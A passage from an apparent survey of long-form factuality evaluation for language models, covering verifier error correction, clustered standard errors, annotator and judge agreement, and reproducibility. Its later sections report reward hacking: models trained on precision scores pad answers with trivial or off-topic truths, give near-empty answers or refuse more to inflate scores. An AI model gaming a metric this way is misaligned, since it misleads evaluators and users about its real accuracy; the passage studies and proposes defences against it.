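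When labels are scarce, another option is to limit how extreme the estimated error rates can be. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the verifier's error rates together, choosing the values that best fit both the human labels and the unlabelled verdicts. It restricts each error rate to a range based on the labels. If the verifier rejected 14 of 20 false claims, for example, its specificity would be restricted to between about 0.57 and 0.79. This introduces some bias when the real rate is outside the range, but the estimates vary less. Shen and colleagues report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than comparable methods. A version that groups items by the verifier's confidence did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when there were few labels. These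 corrections don't help if the labels come from unrepresentative text.

### Claims from one response are not independent

The margins so far assume that the 3,000 claims are independent. They usually provide far less evidence than 3,000 independent claims would, because both the model's errors and the verifier's tend to cluster within responses.

The *intra-response correlation*, ρ, measures how similar the verdicts within a response are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than verdicts from different responses and 1 if every response is entirely accepted or entirely rejected. With an average precision of 0.90, a ρ of 0.2 means that the underlying precision of individual responses has a standard deviation of about 13 points. If each response contains k claims, then n claims carry as much information as

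n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. For 100 responses of 30 claims each and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8, and the 3,000 claims are worth about 440. At a precision of 0.90, the 95% margin grows from 1.1 to 2.8 points, before any allowance for verifier error.

Doubling the length of each response to 60 claims raises the effective number of claims only to about 470, because with a ρ of 0.2 no response can count as more than five independent claims. Doubling the number of prompts instead would raise it to about 880.

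An evaluator doesn't need to know ρ to get the margin right. The *clustered standard error* uses the responses themselves to measure how much the results vary. Let response r contain T_r claims, of which the verifier accepts S_r, let R be the number of responses, and let P be the pooled precision. Then

SE(P) = √[R / (R − 1)] × √[ Σ(S_r − P × T_r)² ] / ΣT_r

Each term in the sum compares the number of accepted claims in a response with the number expected at average precision. Suppose three responses of ten claims each have 10, 10 and 7 accepted. The pooled precision is 0.90, so the differences are 1, 1 and −2, and the standard error is 0.10. Treating the 30 claims as independent would give 0.055. Three responses are too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows that the standard error is larger when the rejected claims are concentrated in one response.

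If the score is an average of per-response precision, as in FActScore, its standard error is the standard deviation of the responses' scores divided by √R, where R is the number of responses. To compare two systems on the same prompts, an evaluator should take the difference in precision for each prompt and apply the same calculation to the differences. Prompts that are hard for one system are often hard for the other, so the differences usually vary less than the scores do.

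Hand-labelled claims from the same response are also correlated. If people label every claim in seven responses, the roughly 200 labels carry only as much information as about 30 independent ones, assuming a within-response correlation ρ of 0.2. Labelling two claims from each of 100 responses would give the equivalent of about 167 independent labels. The effort would be the same or slightly more, since each claim takes time to understand in context.

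The variance formula for the Rogan-Gladen correction also assumes independent claims. An evaluator can adjust for this by replacing p(1 − p)/n with the square of the clustered standard error. In the example with 3,000 claims and 200 well-divided labels, this widens the margin from 5.5 to 6.9 points, even if every calibration claim comes from a different response. The bootstrap is a more general method, which Fiedler uses for questions but not for items that depend on one another. For claims, the evaluator would randomly draw whole responses, with replacement, from both the scored set and the calibration set, recalculate the corrected score, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of these scores gives an interval that accounts for both the uncertainty in the verifier's error rates and the tendency of errors to cluster.

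## How far scores agree across verifiers and repeated runs

The margins of error calculated so far account for a limited number of prompts and an imperfect verifier, but not for rerunning the pipeline on another day, with a different judge model, or with different evidence. Each of these changes can move a score by more than the differences people use it to measure.

### Four kinds of agreement

Suppose two verifiers check the same 100 claims. Both accept 70, both reject 10, and each accepts a different half of the other 20. Both give a score of 80%, although they disagree on 20 claims. Verifiers can also give different scores but the same ranking, as when one scores three systems at 40%, 60% and 80% and another scores them at 55%, 65% and 75%. It therefore helps to check separately whether a pipeline gives the same score on repeated runs, and whether two verifiers give the same verdicts,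 the same scores and the same ranking of systems.

The two verifiers agree on 80% of verdicts, but some of that would happen by chance. If each accepted 80% of claims at random, both would accept a given claim 64% of the time and both would reject it 4% of the time, for a chance agreement of 68%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judges fill:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

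If two verifiers each accept 50 of 100 claims and agree on 80, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. The same raw agreement gives a lower kappa when most claims get the same label.

*Krippendorff's alpha* does a similar job for any number of judges, and it copes with missing labels. It compares disagreement with what chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

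The expected disagreement is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 (160 acceptances and 40 rejections) will differ, which is 2 × 160 × 40 / (200 × 199), or 0.322. Alpha is then 1 − 0.20/0.322, or 0.38, almost the same as kappa.

### The same pipeline, run again

Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses while comparing five methods of training models to be more accurate. Fewer than half of the responses produced identical lists of claims both times. A single reworded claim makes two lists differ, so this result could arise even if only a few claims in a hundred changed between runs. For example, if a response has 28 claims and each has a 97.5% chance of coming out the same, the whole list matches only 49% of the time.

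A separate test, using a version of SAFE, measured how much a total score varies between runs. Two evaluations of one model on 64 prompts gave F1@100 scores 1.51 points apart, with a 95% interval for the difference of −2.1 to 5.0. A model trained with FactAlign had earlier beaten its base model by 2.72 points in separate runs, but a gap of that size could have been noise. A second comparison scored both models on 190 prompts in one session, with the same judge and the same state of the search system. The gain was 2.68 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 4.2, so the improvement was probably real.

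Using more prompts reduces this noise. If the noise is independent between prompts, the interval for a repeated run would narrow from about ±3.5 points with 64 prompts to about ±1.3 with 500. More prompts would not help if the provider updated the judge model between runs, because the update could shift all the scores in the same direction.

Changing the prompts had a much larger effect. FactAlign's evaluation uses LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics that a language model writes by following a published procedure. When Amatya and colleagues used a version generated in 2026 instead of 2024, the same model weights scored about 19 points differently, seven times the gain from FactAlign. The services behind the pipeline may also have changed, so the prompts may not account for the whole difference. Even so, comparing a new model's score on the new prompts with a published score on the old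 ones would mostly measure the change of prompts.

### The same claims, different evidence

Amatya and colleagues also kept the claims and the verifier fixed and changed only the evidence. VeriScore had checked each claim in their biographies against ten web search results, and they rechecked the claims against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. For the untrained model, average precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5. The Wikipedia passages supported about two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported, while the web results supported nearly all the claims that the passages did.

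The two sets of verdicts matched on 72.9% of the untrained model's claims. Chance alone would produce about 54% agreement, given how many claims each source supported. Kappa is therefore only about 0.41, even though the same verifier read the same claims.

The models' ranking also changed with the source used to check their claims. The models trained with FLAME and FactGRPO scored about a point below the untrained model against web search but above it against Wikipedia, where FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. Both wrote fewer claims per biography than the untrained model, and they may have kept to the kind of facts an encyclopedia covers. KnowRL's model scored significantly worse than the untrained model with either source.

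An earlier change of evidence source affected scores less. In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with a Wikipedia search to save money, and reported very little difference in preliminary tests. The number of supported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and the number of unsupported claims at 0.82, though the second correlation leaves about a third of the variation in unsupported claims unexplained. Still, when Amatya and colleagues rebuilt this search system, FactAlign's gain was 3.13 points, close to the 2.68 with web search.

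The outcomes probably differ partly because the verifiers could search different amounts of Wikipedia. Huang and Chen's system searched 33 million passages from the whole encyclopedia, while the biography check used a single article. A claim about a singer's record label may be supported by the article on the label but not by the one on the singer.

Verdicts based on one source of evidence can be almost useless for predicting verdicts based on another. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) collected 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers, such as the claim that a paper lacks a certain experiment. Two language models labelled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined, and a person settled their disagreements. The team ran this procedure twice, once with the discussion between authors and reviewers as evidence and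 once with the paper itself.

The final labels based on the paper and those based on the discussion matched for only 175 claims, or 21.9%. Given the frequency of each label, chance alone would produce about 163 matches, so kappa is about 0.02. Matches at this rate are weak evidence that the labels are right, though Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues treat the 175 claims as a subset with especially reliable labels. The low agreement makes sense because an author can concede a point in discussion that the paper's text doesn't settle. Checking against the paper left 359 claims undetermined, compared with 84 for the discussion.

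### A human audit of 300 claims

To find out how often VeriScore's verdicts were right, two of Amatya's team independently labelled the same 300 claims. They took 50 from each of six models, and no more than one from any response. Of the 300, 200 came from biographies and 100 from answers to general factual instructions. VeriScore had accepted half of the claims and rejected the other half, and a language model had marked half as relevant to the prompt and half as irrelevant. The annotators saw the evidence but not the automatic labels. They counted a claim as supported only if the evidence backed every part of it. They could also answer that they were unable to tell, which the analysis treats as unsupported.

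Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims. For example, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles from some biographies and marked them as supported. The table shows agreement on the remaining items. Its last two columns compare the automatic labels with the annotators' label on items where both annotators agreed.

| Question | Agreement between annotators | Kappa | Automatic label's agreement with both | Kappa |
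|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does web evidence support the claim? | 77.8% | 0.50 | 84.2% | 0.65 |
| Does Wikipedia support the claim? | 82.1% | 0.64 | 77.5% | 0.50 |
| Is the claim relevant? | 84.2% | 0.54 | 86.2% | 0.62 |

The annotators agreed more often on whether a claim was relevant than on whether Wikipedia supported it, but kappa was lower for relevance, presumably because they used one relevance label much more than the other.

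VeriScore agreed with the two annotators 79.7% and 75.1% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (77.8%). It seems to agree with people more often than this when the annotators are taken together, partly because that comparison leaves out every claim on which they differed. We cannot tell from an audit with this much human disagreement whether the verifier is better or worse than a single careful person.

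VeriScore's acceptances are more reliable than its rejections. Where the annotators agreed, they confirmed 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Amatya and colleagues conclude that its precision scores are, if anything, too low. By a rough calculation, if 97% of accepted claims and 35% of rejected ones are really supported, the untrained model's precision would be about 57% instead of 35% on biographies, and about 73% instead of 62% on the general instructions. These corrected figures are probably less exact than they look, since the rates behind them come from the easier claims and pool all six models, but wrongful rejections clearly lower the scores of weak systems more than those of strong ones.

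The relevance labels had the same weakness. The annotators agreed with the language model on 99% of the claims it kept as relevant but only 55% of those it removed, so removing claims based on its labels lowers precision too much.

### Experts and trained annotators

Professional fact-checkers don't necessarily agree more. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), specialists with fact-checking experience judged about 300 claims from AI answers about politics and current events. Their alpha was 0.39 (interval 0.26 to 0.51). Alpha was 0.83 when experts classified the sources that answers cited, for example as scholarly or journalistic.

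Most of the difference between the alpha of 0.39 and the kappa of 0.50 in the 300-claim audit may come from the mix of true and false claims. About a fifth of the NewsBench test claims were false. If the experts used the labels in that proportion, they agreed on about 80% of claims, slightly more often than Amatya's annotators.

The experts' written reasons show that when they disagreed, they usually had the same facts, but some applied the standard more strictly than others. One claim was that "most states" openly say the structure of the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could know which governments had said so and still disagree about whether that supports "most". The experts were told to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, so each had to decide what counted as clear.

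The benchmark's automatic judge was stricter than the experts. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. For instance, one answer stated that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, although some remained. The experts may have missed a fair number of errors.

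Two annotators agreed far better on the Peerify claims, labelling 300 of them with a kappa of about 0.96 despite having four labels to choose from. The authors' replies to reviewers probably helped, since authors often state outright whether the reviewer was right.

High agreement within one team doesn't mean that another team would give the same labels. In *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) trained three linguistics students to label claims in conversations from existing datasets that already had human labels. The students agreed closely with one another (alpha = 0.83), but their consensus differed from the older label for 26.4% of the conversational turns, usually because they found something unverifiable in a turn that the earlier annotators had passed. The earlier annotators had not checked claim by claim, which may explain much of the difference.

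Lewis and colleagues also measured whether people identify the same claims. The students started from a list that a language model had written and could add, edit or delete claims. The average overlap between two students' lists was 0.75, calculated as the number of claims they shared divided by the number of distinct claims across both lists. Two lists of seven claims that share six have this overlap. An overlap of 0.75 is fairly high, but the students were editing the same draft, and lists written from scratch would probably have less in common. The alpha of 0.83 covers only claims that appeared on the lists being compared, so it leaves out disagreements about what the claims were.

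### Agreement between strong models

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how much ambiguous items affect comparisons between verifiers. They drew 1,749 statements, each with a document and a human label, from 14 datasets. Four language models checked every statement. When a model contradicted the human label, three further language-model judges assessed its reasoning. If all three approved, the statement went to human annotators, who had 344 statements to inspect.

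The annotators' first verdicts on these matched only 52.4% of the time, which is unsurprising because the selection had picked out difficult cases. After a second look, the team concluded that 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the models had been wrong about the other 68. In an ambiguous case, a document might give 1000.3 where the statement has 1000, or a news story might mention the "Red Devils" without explaining that this means Manchester United.

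Seo and colleagues then compared two of the strongest models of the time, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given the same documents, the models agreed on 85.3% of the clear statements and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. If both models used the two labels about equally often, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.71 and 0.38.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous statements also changed the ranking of nine verifiers. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, behind o1 and two other larger models. Language models had proposed all the corrections, which may have favoured verifiers that reason in a similar way. However, people confirmed each correction, and the four models that proposed them were not in the ranking.

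The scores on the ambiguous statements need careful interpretation for a similar reason. Guessing would get a macro-F1 of about 50, but o1 scored 9.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 13.5. A statement could only enter this group if a strong model had contradicted its label with plausible reasoning, so o1's low score mostly means that it reasoned as those models did, and is little evidence of how good a verifier it is.

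Models have more ways to disagree when they choose among four labels instead of two. Before a person intervened, the two models that labelled the Peerify claims gave the same label to 60.0% of them when given the discussion and 57.4% when given the paper.

### When rankings hold

Rankings are often more stable than scores. When Min and colleagues used the ChatGPT and LLaMA verifiers from their 2023 study to score biographies by a dozen models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99. The human study suggests why, since the ChatGPT verifier there scored both InstructGPT and ChatGPT about 6.5 points higher than the LLaMA verifier did, leaving the gap between the two systems almost the same under both verifiers. Such a shift doesn't affect a correlation, which would still be perfect if one verifier's scores were always exactly half the other's.

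Whether verifiers rank systems the same way also depends on how far apart the systems' scores are. If the scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a correlation of 0.99 still allows the second verifier's scores to deviate from a straight line by almost 3 points, typically. That hardly matters when systems are far apart. If the standard deviation were only 3 points, the same deviations would lower the correlation to about 0.7, and systems with similar scores would often swap ranks. In the 2023 study, the ChatGPT verifier put PerplexityAI 7.2 points ahead of ChatGPT, while the LLaMA verifier put it only 2.9 points ahead.

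The same pattern appeared when Amatya and colleagues changed the judge on TruthfulQA, where the judge grades each short answer as a whole. Replacing GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels and raised all six models' accuracy scores by 2 to 6 points. Only the top two models changed places, and they were less than half a point apart under the new judge. The two weakest models stayed far behind.

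Their reproduction of FLAME is another example. They retrained four versions of a Llama 2 model and scored their biographies with FActScore:

| Version | Published score | Reproduced score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning and preference training | 42.3 | 51.6 |
| Factuality-aware fine-tuning | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| FLAME (both stages factuality-aware) | 47.9 | 54.2 |

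Every score rose by 5 to 9 points. The models stayed in the same order, but the gap between the best and worst shrank from 7.2 points to 3.0, and FLAME's lead over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 3.2 to 0.3. The models were retrained as well as rescored, so the table doesn't show how much of the change came from the models and how much from the measurement.

In NewsBench's more recent ranking, the judge marked 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims false, compared with 3.07% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.62% for Grok 4.3 and 4.30% for Claude Opus 4.7. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the judge's false verdicts are right or defensible. If the remaining 15% made up the same share of each model's false verdicts, removing them would lower all four rates without changing the order. But the share may differ between models, because the judge runs on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. If it makes some of the same factual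 mistakes as GPT-5.5, it will miss GPT-5.5's errors more often than other models' errors. GPT-5.5's lead is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but a judge from another company would be a useful check.

### Retired and updated models

Many pipelines depend on commercial models that the provider can change or withdraw. The original evaluation of FLAME used gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4, to compare how helpful two models' answers were, and FLAME's model won 51.2% of the comparisons. OpenAI had retired that version by the time Amatya and colleagues tried to repeat the evaluation. Their retrained model won 37.7% with gpt-4-turbo as the judge. They also had to replace two unreleased components used in training, so they could not tell how much of the 13.5-point difference came from the judge, and nobody can now rerun the comparison with the original judge to find out.

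A silent update is harder to notice than a withdrawal because the service keeps its name and only the verdicts change. Pinning a dated version prevents silent updates for as long as the provider offers that version.

A model with published weights avoids both problems, because anyone can keep a copy. *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilt the FActScore procedure so that open models can do both the splitting and the checking. Google's Gemma did best overall among the models tested, and the final set-up's results correlated at 0.99 with the original FActScore results. This is good evidence that open models can reproduce the original comparisons, but a high correlation doesn't show that the scores themselves match.

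Open models can be less accurate than closed ones at splitting text into claims. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues split peer reviews with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, partly so that others could regenerate or extend their dataset. Compared with a reference list of claims, 89% of the claims it produced were correct, and it found 59% of those on the list. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 99% and 82%. The researchers accepted the lower accuracy because a missing claim only reduces coverage, whereas a badly formed one makes the later steps unreliable. Missing claims matter more when measuring factual precision, because a splitter that tends to miss a certain kind of claim will bias the score.

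Running an open model also doesn't guarantee identical output, because the software may still choose words at random unless the evaluator fixes the settings that control this. Even scores that repeat exactly can be wrong, since the pipeline can make the same mistakes on every run.

### Panels of several judges

An evaluator can reduce the influence of any one model's quirks by taking the majority verdict of several judge models. If three judges are each wrong 14% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time. With five judges, the figure falls to about 2%.

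Real judges share many of their errors. On Seo and colleagues' clear statements, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were each wrong about 14% of the time, assuming macro-F1 is close to accuracy here. Since they disagreed on 14.7% of statements, they must both have been wrong on about 7%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on only about 2%. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes that remain in the labels.

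A simple model shows how this affects a panel. Suppose all judges get the same 6.3% of statements wrong, and each makes independent errors on 8.5% of the rest. This reproduces both the 14% error rate and the 7% overlap. A majority vote of three judges is then wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority vote of five about 7%. Adding judges cannot bring the rate below 6.3%. Most of the benefit comes from the first two extra judges, and judges from different companies are likely to help more than three versions of the same model.

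The final Peerify labels, produced by two models and a person, matched those of human annotators on 90.3% of 300 claims. These appear to be the labels based on the discussion, for which the person settled the 40% of cases where the models disagreed. If the person's decisions always matched the later human labels, the models were right about 84% of the time when they agreed. On the same assumption, GPT-5-mini alone would have been right on only about 70% of all claims, because the person sided with it in 49% of the disagreements. The 90.3% agreement therefore depends on a good deal of human work, and automatic labelling alone would do worse.

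In the same data, the person rejected both models' labels in 8% of the disagreements over the discussion and 10% of those over the paper. A majority vote with a third model would often have broken the tie in these cases, but the winning label would have been wrong.

Disagreement among the judges on a panel is probably more useful for deciding which claims people should check. Seo and colleagues used it this way, and their annotators had to read only a fifth of the statements. The evaluator should also have people check a random sample of the claims the judges agree on.

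### What to fix and publish

A score has to be repeatable in two senses. Other people should be able to recalculate it from the same material, and they should be able to run the whole procedure again and get a similar result. For the calculation to be repeatable, the evaluator has to publish the material:

- **Prompts and responses.** These should be the exact texts, since following the same recipe for writing prompts can produce a set that gives very different scores.
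- **Claims and verdicts.** With the full list for each response, a reader can test another verifier without splitting the text again, or recalculate the score under other rules.
- **Evidence.** For a fixed source, this means the date of the copy and how the program divides and searches it. For web search, it means the passages the judge saw, because the same query may return other pages next month.
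- **Scoring rules.** The report should state how it treats refusals, empty responses and undecided claims, how it averages, and which value of K it uses.

Repeating the procedure also requires the prompts given to the splitter and the verifier, the exact version of every model, the settings that control randomness, and the date of each run. Amatya and colleagues record most of these in their code repository and mark the rest as missing. The published code should also match the description. In several projects that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, the settings in the released code differed from those in the paper.

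Scores still vary somewhat between runs even when all this is published, and the evaluator should report how much. The evaluator can run the complete pipeline at least twice on the same responses and give the difference in the total score, with an interval, and the share of verdicts that changed. Testing a second judge and a second evidence source on a sample would show how far the result depends on those choices. If these changes reverse the order of two systems, the evaluator should not claim that either is better.

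A report should also include each human annotator's separate labels, the instructions they followed and the cases they could not decide. It should give raw agreement alongside kappa or alpha, because either can mislead without the other. It should also give the share of the verifier's acceptances that people confirmed and the share of its rejections that they confirmed.

Anyone comparing a new system with an old one should score both again in the same session, using the old system's saved responses if that system is no longer available. When Amatya and colleagues did this for FactAlign, they could detect a gain of under 3 points even though the scale had shifted by 19.

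## How a high score can come from an unreliable answer

Even when a score is reproducible and every verdict behind it is right, the answer can be useless or misleading. A model can reach high factual precision through better knowledge, but also by repeating itself, stating the obvious, changing the subject, giving almost no information or refusing to answer hard questions. A response can also arrange true statements so that the reader forms a false belief.

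### Repetition and trivial truths

Suppose a response makes 20 claims and 10 are supported, so its precision is 50%. Adding 30 supported claims raises its precision to 40/50, or 80%, but the response still contains the same 10 unsupported claims.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested two easy ways to fill an answer with true claims. The first is to repeat one fact, as in a sample text that says in about twenty different ways that the actor Kalki Koechlin is Indian. The second is to state trivial facts, such as that the actor Song Kang has a name, can breathe and will not live forever. The researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2, to write like this in reply to an ordinary request for a biography. The table shows the scores with and without Core, the filter they propose.

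| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary text | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, trivial text | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive text | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trivial text | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive text | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

GPT-2 scored far higher by writing trivial statements than Mistral did by writing ordinary biographies. Repetition didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it.

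Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported claims false, and appended padding. Fewer than ten extra sentences were enough to make the corrupted biographies score higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with Core.

### How Core selects claims

Core works between the splitter and the verifier. It picks a subset of the claims, and only those count towards precision. Each claim c gets a weight for how informative it is:

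w(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a list of statements that are true of almost any subject of a given kind. For biographies, it includes "X is a person", "X breathes" and "X is famous". A trained model estimates how probable a claim is given each of these statements, and Core uses the highest estimate. A claim that follows from one of the statements has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. Core then subtracts a small constant from every weight, which makes the weights of such claims slightly negative, so it never selects them.

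Core selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim entails another and a fixed share of the claims follow from the text they came from. The second condition guards against claims that the splitter adds without support in the text.

Suppose a splitter produces four claims:

1. Marie Curie existed.
2. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize.
3. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics.
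4. Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in medicine.

Ordinary precision is 3/4. Core drops claim 1 as trivial. If the model assigns a probability of 5% to claim 2 and 1% each to claims 3 and 4, their weights are 3.0, 4.6 and 4.6. Claims 3 and 4 each entail claim 2, so Core can't keep claim 2 with either of them. It keeps claims 3 and 4, which have the highest total weight, 9.2, and the score is 1/2. Adding five rewordings of claim 3 wouldn't change the score, because they all entail one another and Core keeps only one.

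The weights also handle responses that hedge by stating every possibility. If a response claims that a coin landed both heads and tails, splitting it gives one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. If the list also contains the combined claim, Core selects it instead of the two parts, because it is less probable than both parts being true would be if they were independent. The combined claim is false, so the score is 0.

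### True statements about something else

Some padding is informative but irrelevant to the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe how an early version of their model answered when asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

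Amatya and colleagues collected similar cases when they retrained a model with the same method, which they call FactGRPO. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple. It answered a request for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa with facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on a precision measure whose maximum is just under 1. It was honest about the lack of information, but someone who saw only the score would think the model had a lot of information about him.

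Informativeness weights alone don't filter out irrelevant claims. For example, they don't give a low weight to the location of the Shaolin Temple, because it doesn't follow from "X is a person". Jiang and colleagues therefore set a claim's weight to 0 if a language model judges the sentence it came from irrelevant to the prompt.

### Very short answers and refusals

Precision can reward very short answers. Biographies from the model trained with FAITH averaged 3 words and 0.6 claims, while the untrained model's averaged 274 words. Even with empty responses counted as 0, the FAITH model's precision was 37.4%, the highest of the six models Amatya and colleagues compared, and the untrained model's was 35.1%. The problem shows up in F1@K, which was far lower for FAITH than for the untrained model.

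Refusing has a similar effect on any score that leaves refusals out. The KnowRL model that refused 93% of SimpleQA questions is an extreme case, but refusing slightly more often can also raise the score. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, training with FLAME raised the refusal rate from 81.2% to 85.1%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, even though the number of correct answers fell from 34 to 32.

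### True events in a misleading order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example of a story that misleads even though none of its events are invented. Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If a retelling puts her outing with John first, Mike's violence looks like a reaction to it, and part of the blame shifts to Amy.

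Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 long texts, either television transcripts or literary works, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o mini turned every summary into misleading versions in three steps:

1. It broke the summary into separate events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the events by a controlled amount.
3. The model wrote a new summary one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after everything already in the text.

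The amount of shuffling is the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. The easiest versions to detect have 80 to 90% of pairs reversed, and the hardest have 5 to 15%. Human annotators checked 200 of the misleading summaries and found that at least 96% changed the meaning and at least 98% kept the events intact.

If a summary shuffles the order of events, a verifier that checks one event at a time will still find each event in the source. The shuffled summary yields the same list of claims as the correct one, so it gets the same score. A splitter could in principle add claims such as "Mike became violent after Amy went out with John", which the source would contradict, but the summary mostly implies such relations through the order of its sentences.

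The table gives the AUROC of several evaluators for telling correct summaries from misleading ones, where 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Evaluator | Most shuffled | Least shuffled | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, claim by claim | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

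All existing evaluators averaged below 0.65. FActScore did no better than chance, although it used GPT-4o mini, which scored 0.64 when given the whole text. Newer and larger models may well do better with the whole text, but a stronger verifier wouldn't help if it still checked one event at a time.

DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates claims about events from descriptive claims, such as someone's profession, and checks both kinds against the source. A language model then puts the correct events in order twice, once according to the source and once according to the summary. The score is

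α × S_E × S_O + (1 − α) × S_D

where α is the share of claims that are about events, S_E and S_D are the precision of the event claims and the descriptive claims, and S_O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. In the story of Amy and Mike, putting the outing first reverses two of the three pairs, so S_O is 1/3. With three event claims and one descriptive claim, all true, the score is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25, or 0.50. Ordinary precision would be 100%.

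DoveScore beats FActScore by almost 15 points and the best of the other piecemeal methods by more than 8. But it is only one point better than asking the same model to judge the whole text, and slightly worse on the least shuffled summaries. The formula explains some of this weakness. A summary of ten events has 45 pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events lowers the event score by only about 2%, even if one caused the other. A few mistakes in checking the claims would outweigh that difference.

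### When the score becomes a training target

A model that hasn't been trained to raise its score will pad its answers or change the subject only occasionally. That changes when developers use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, so the model will learn to pad if padding raises the score.

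Developers have known about this for some time. Huang and Chen pointed out in 2024 that a model could get very high precision by making only the one statement it was surest of, and they trained FactAlign on F1@100 instead. Chen and colleagues went further and rewarded three qualities at once. With T claims in a response, of which S are supported, the reward is

S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

The terms stand for precision, detail and relevance. J is 1 if a judge model picks the response over one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

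Checking claims during training has to be fast. VeriScore took about two minutes per response, and Chen and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel, with a verifier running on 32 GPUs. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with several versions of the reward and tested each on six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's.

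| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues chose precision and relevance for their main model. Its precision rose by 23.1 points, its answers contained 23% more supported claims, and its win rate was above 50%.

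The model in the third row shows that claim-level scores alone can be misleading. It had the highest precision and 63% more supported claims than the untrained model, so it would also have scored well on F1@K, but it had the lowest win rate. When Chen and colleagues read its answers, they found general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

Even the version they chose gives only a small reward for relevance. With μ set to 0.1, an off-topic response with a precision term of 0.93 still gets about twice the total reward of a relevant one with a precision term of 0.35 and the full bonus. The bonus was still enough to keep the win rate up in their experiments, perhaps because few responses were that far off topic.

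The reported gains were also measured only by automatic judges. Chen and colleagues used different verifier models for training and testing, which makes it less likely that the system just learned one verifier's quirks. But both verifiers follow VeriScore's procedure and give credit for irrelevant claims. Chen and colleagues didn't include a human check because of the cost. At the 2023 FActScore study's rate of $4 per response, checking 100 responses from each of two models would cost $800, which seems modest for a project of this size.

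### What the reproduction found

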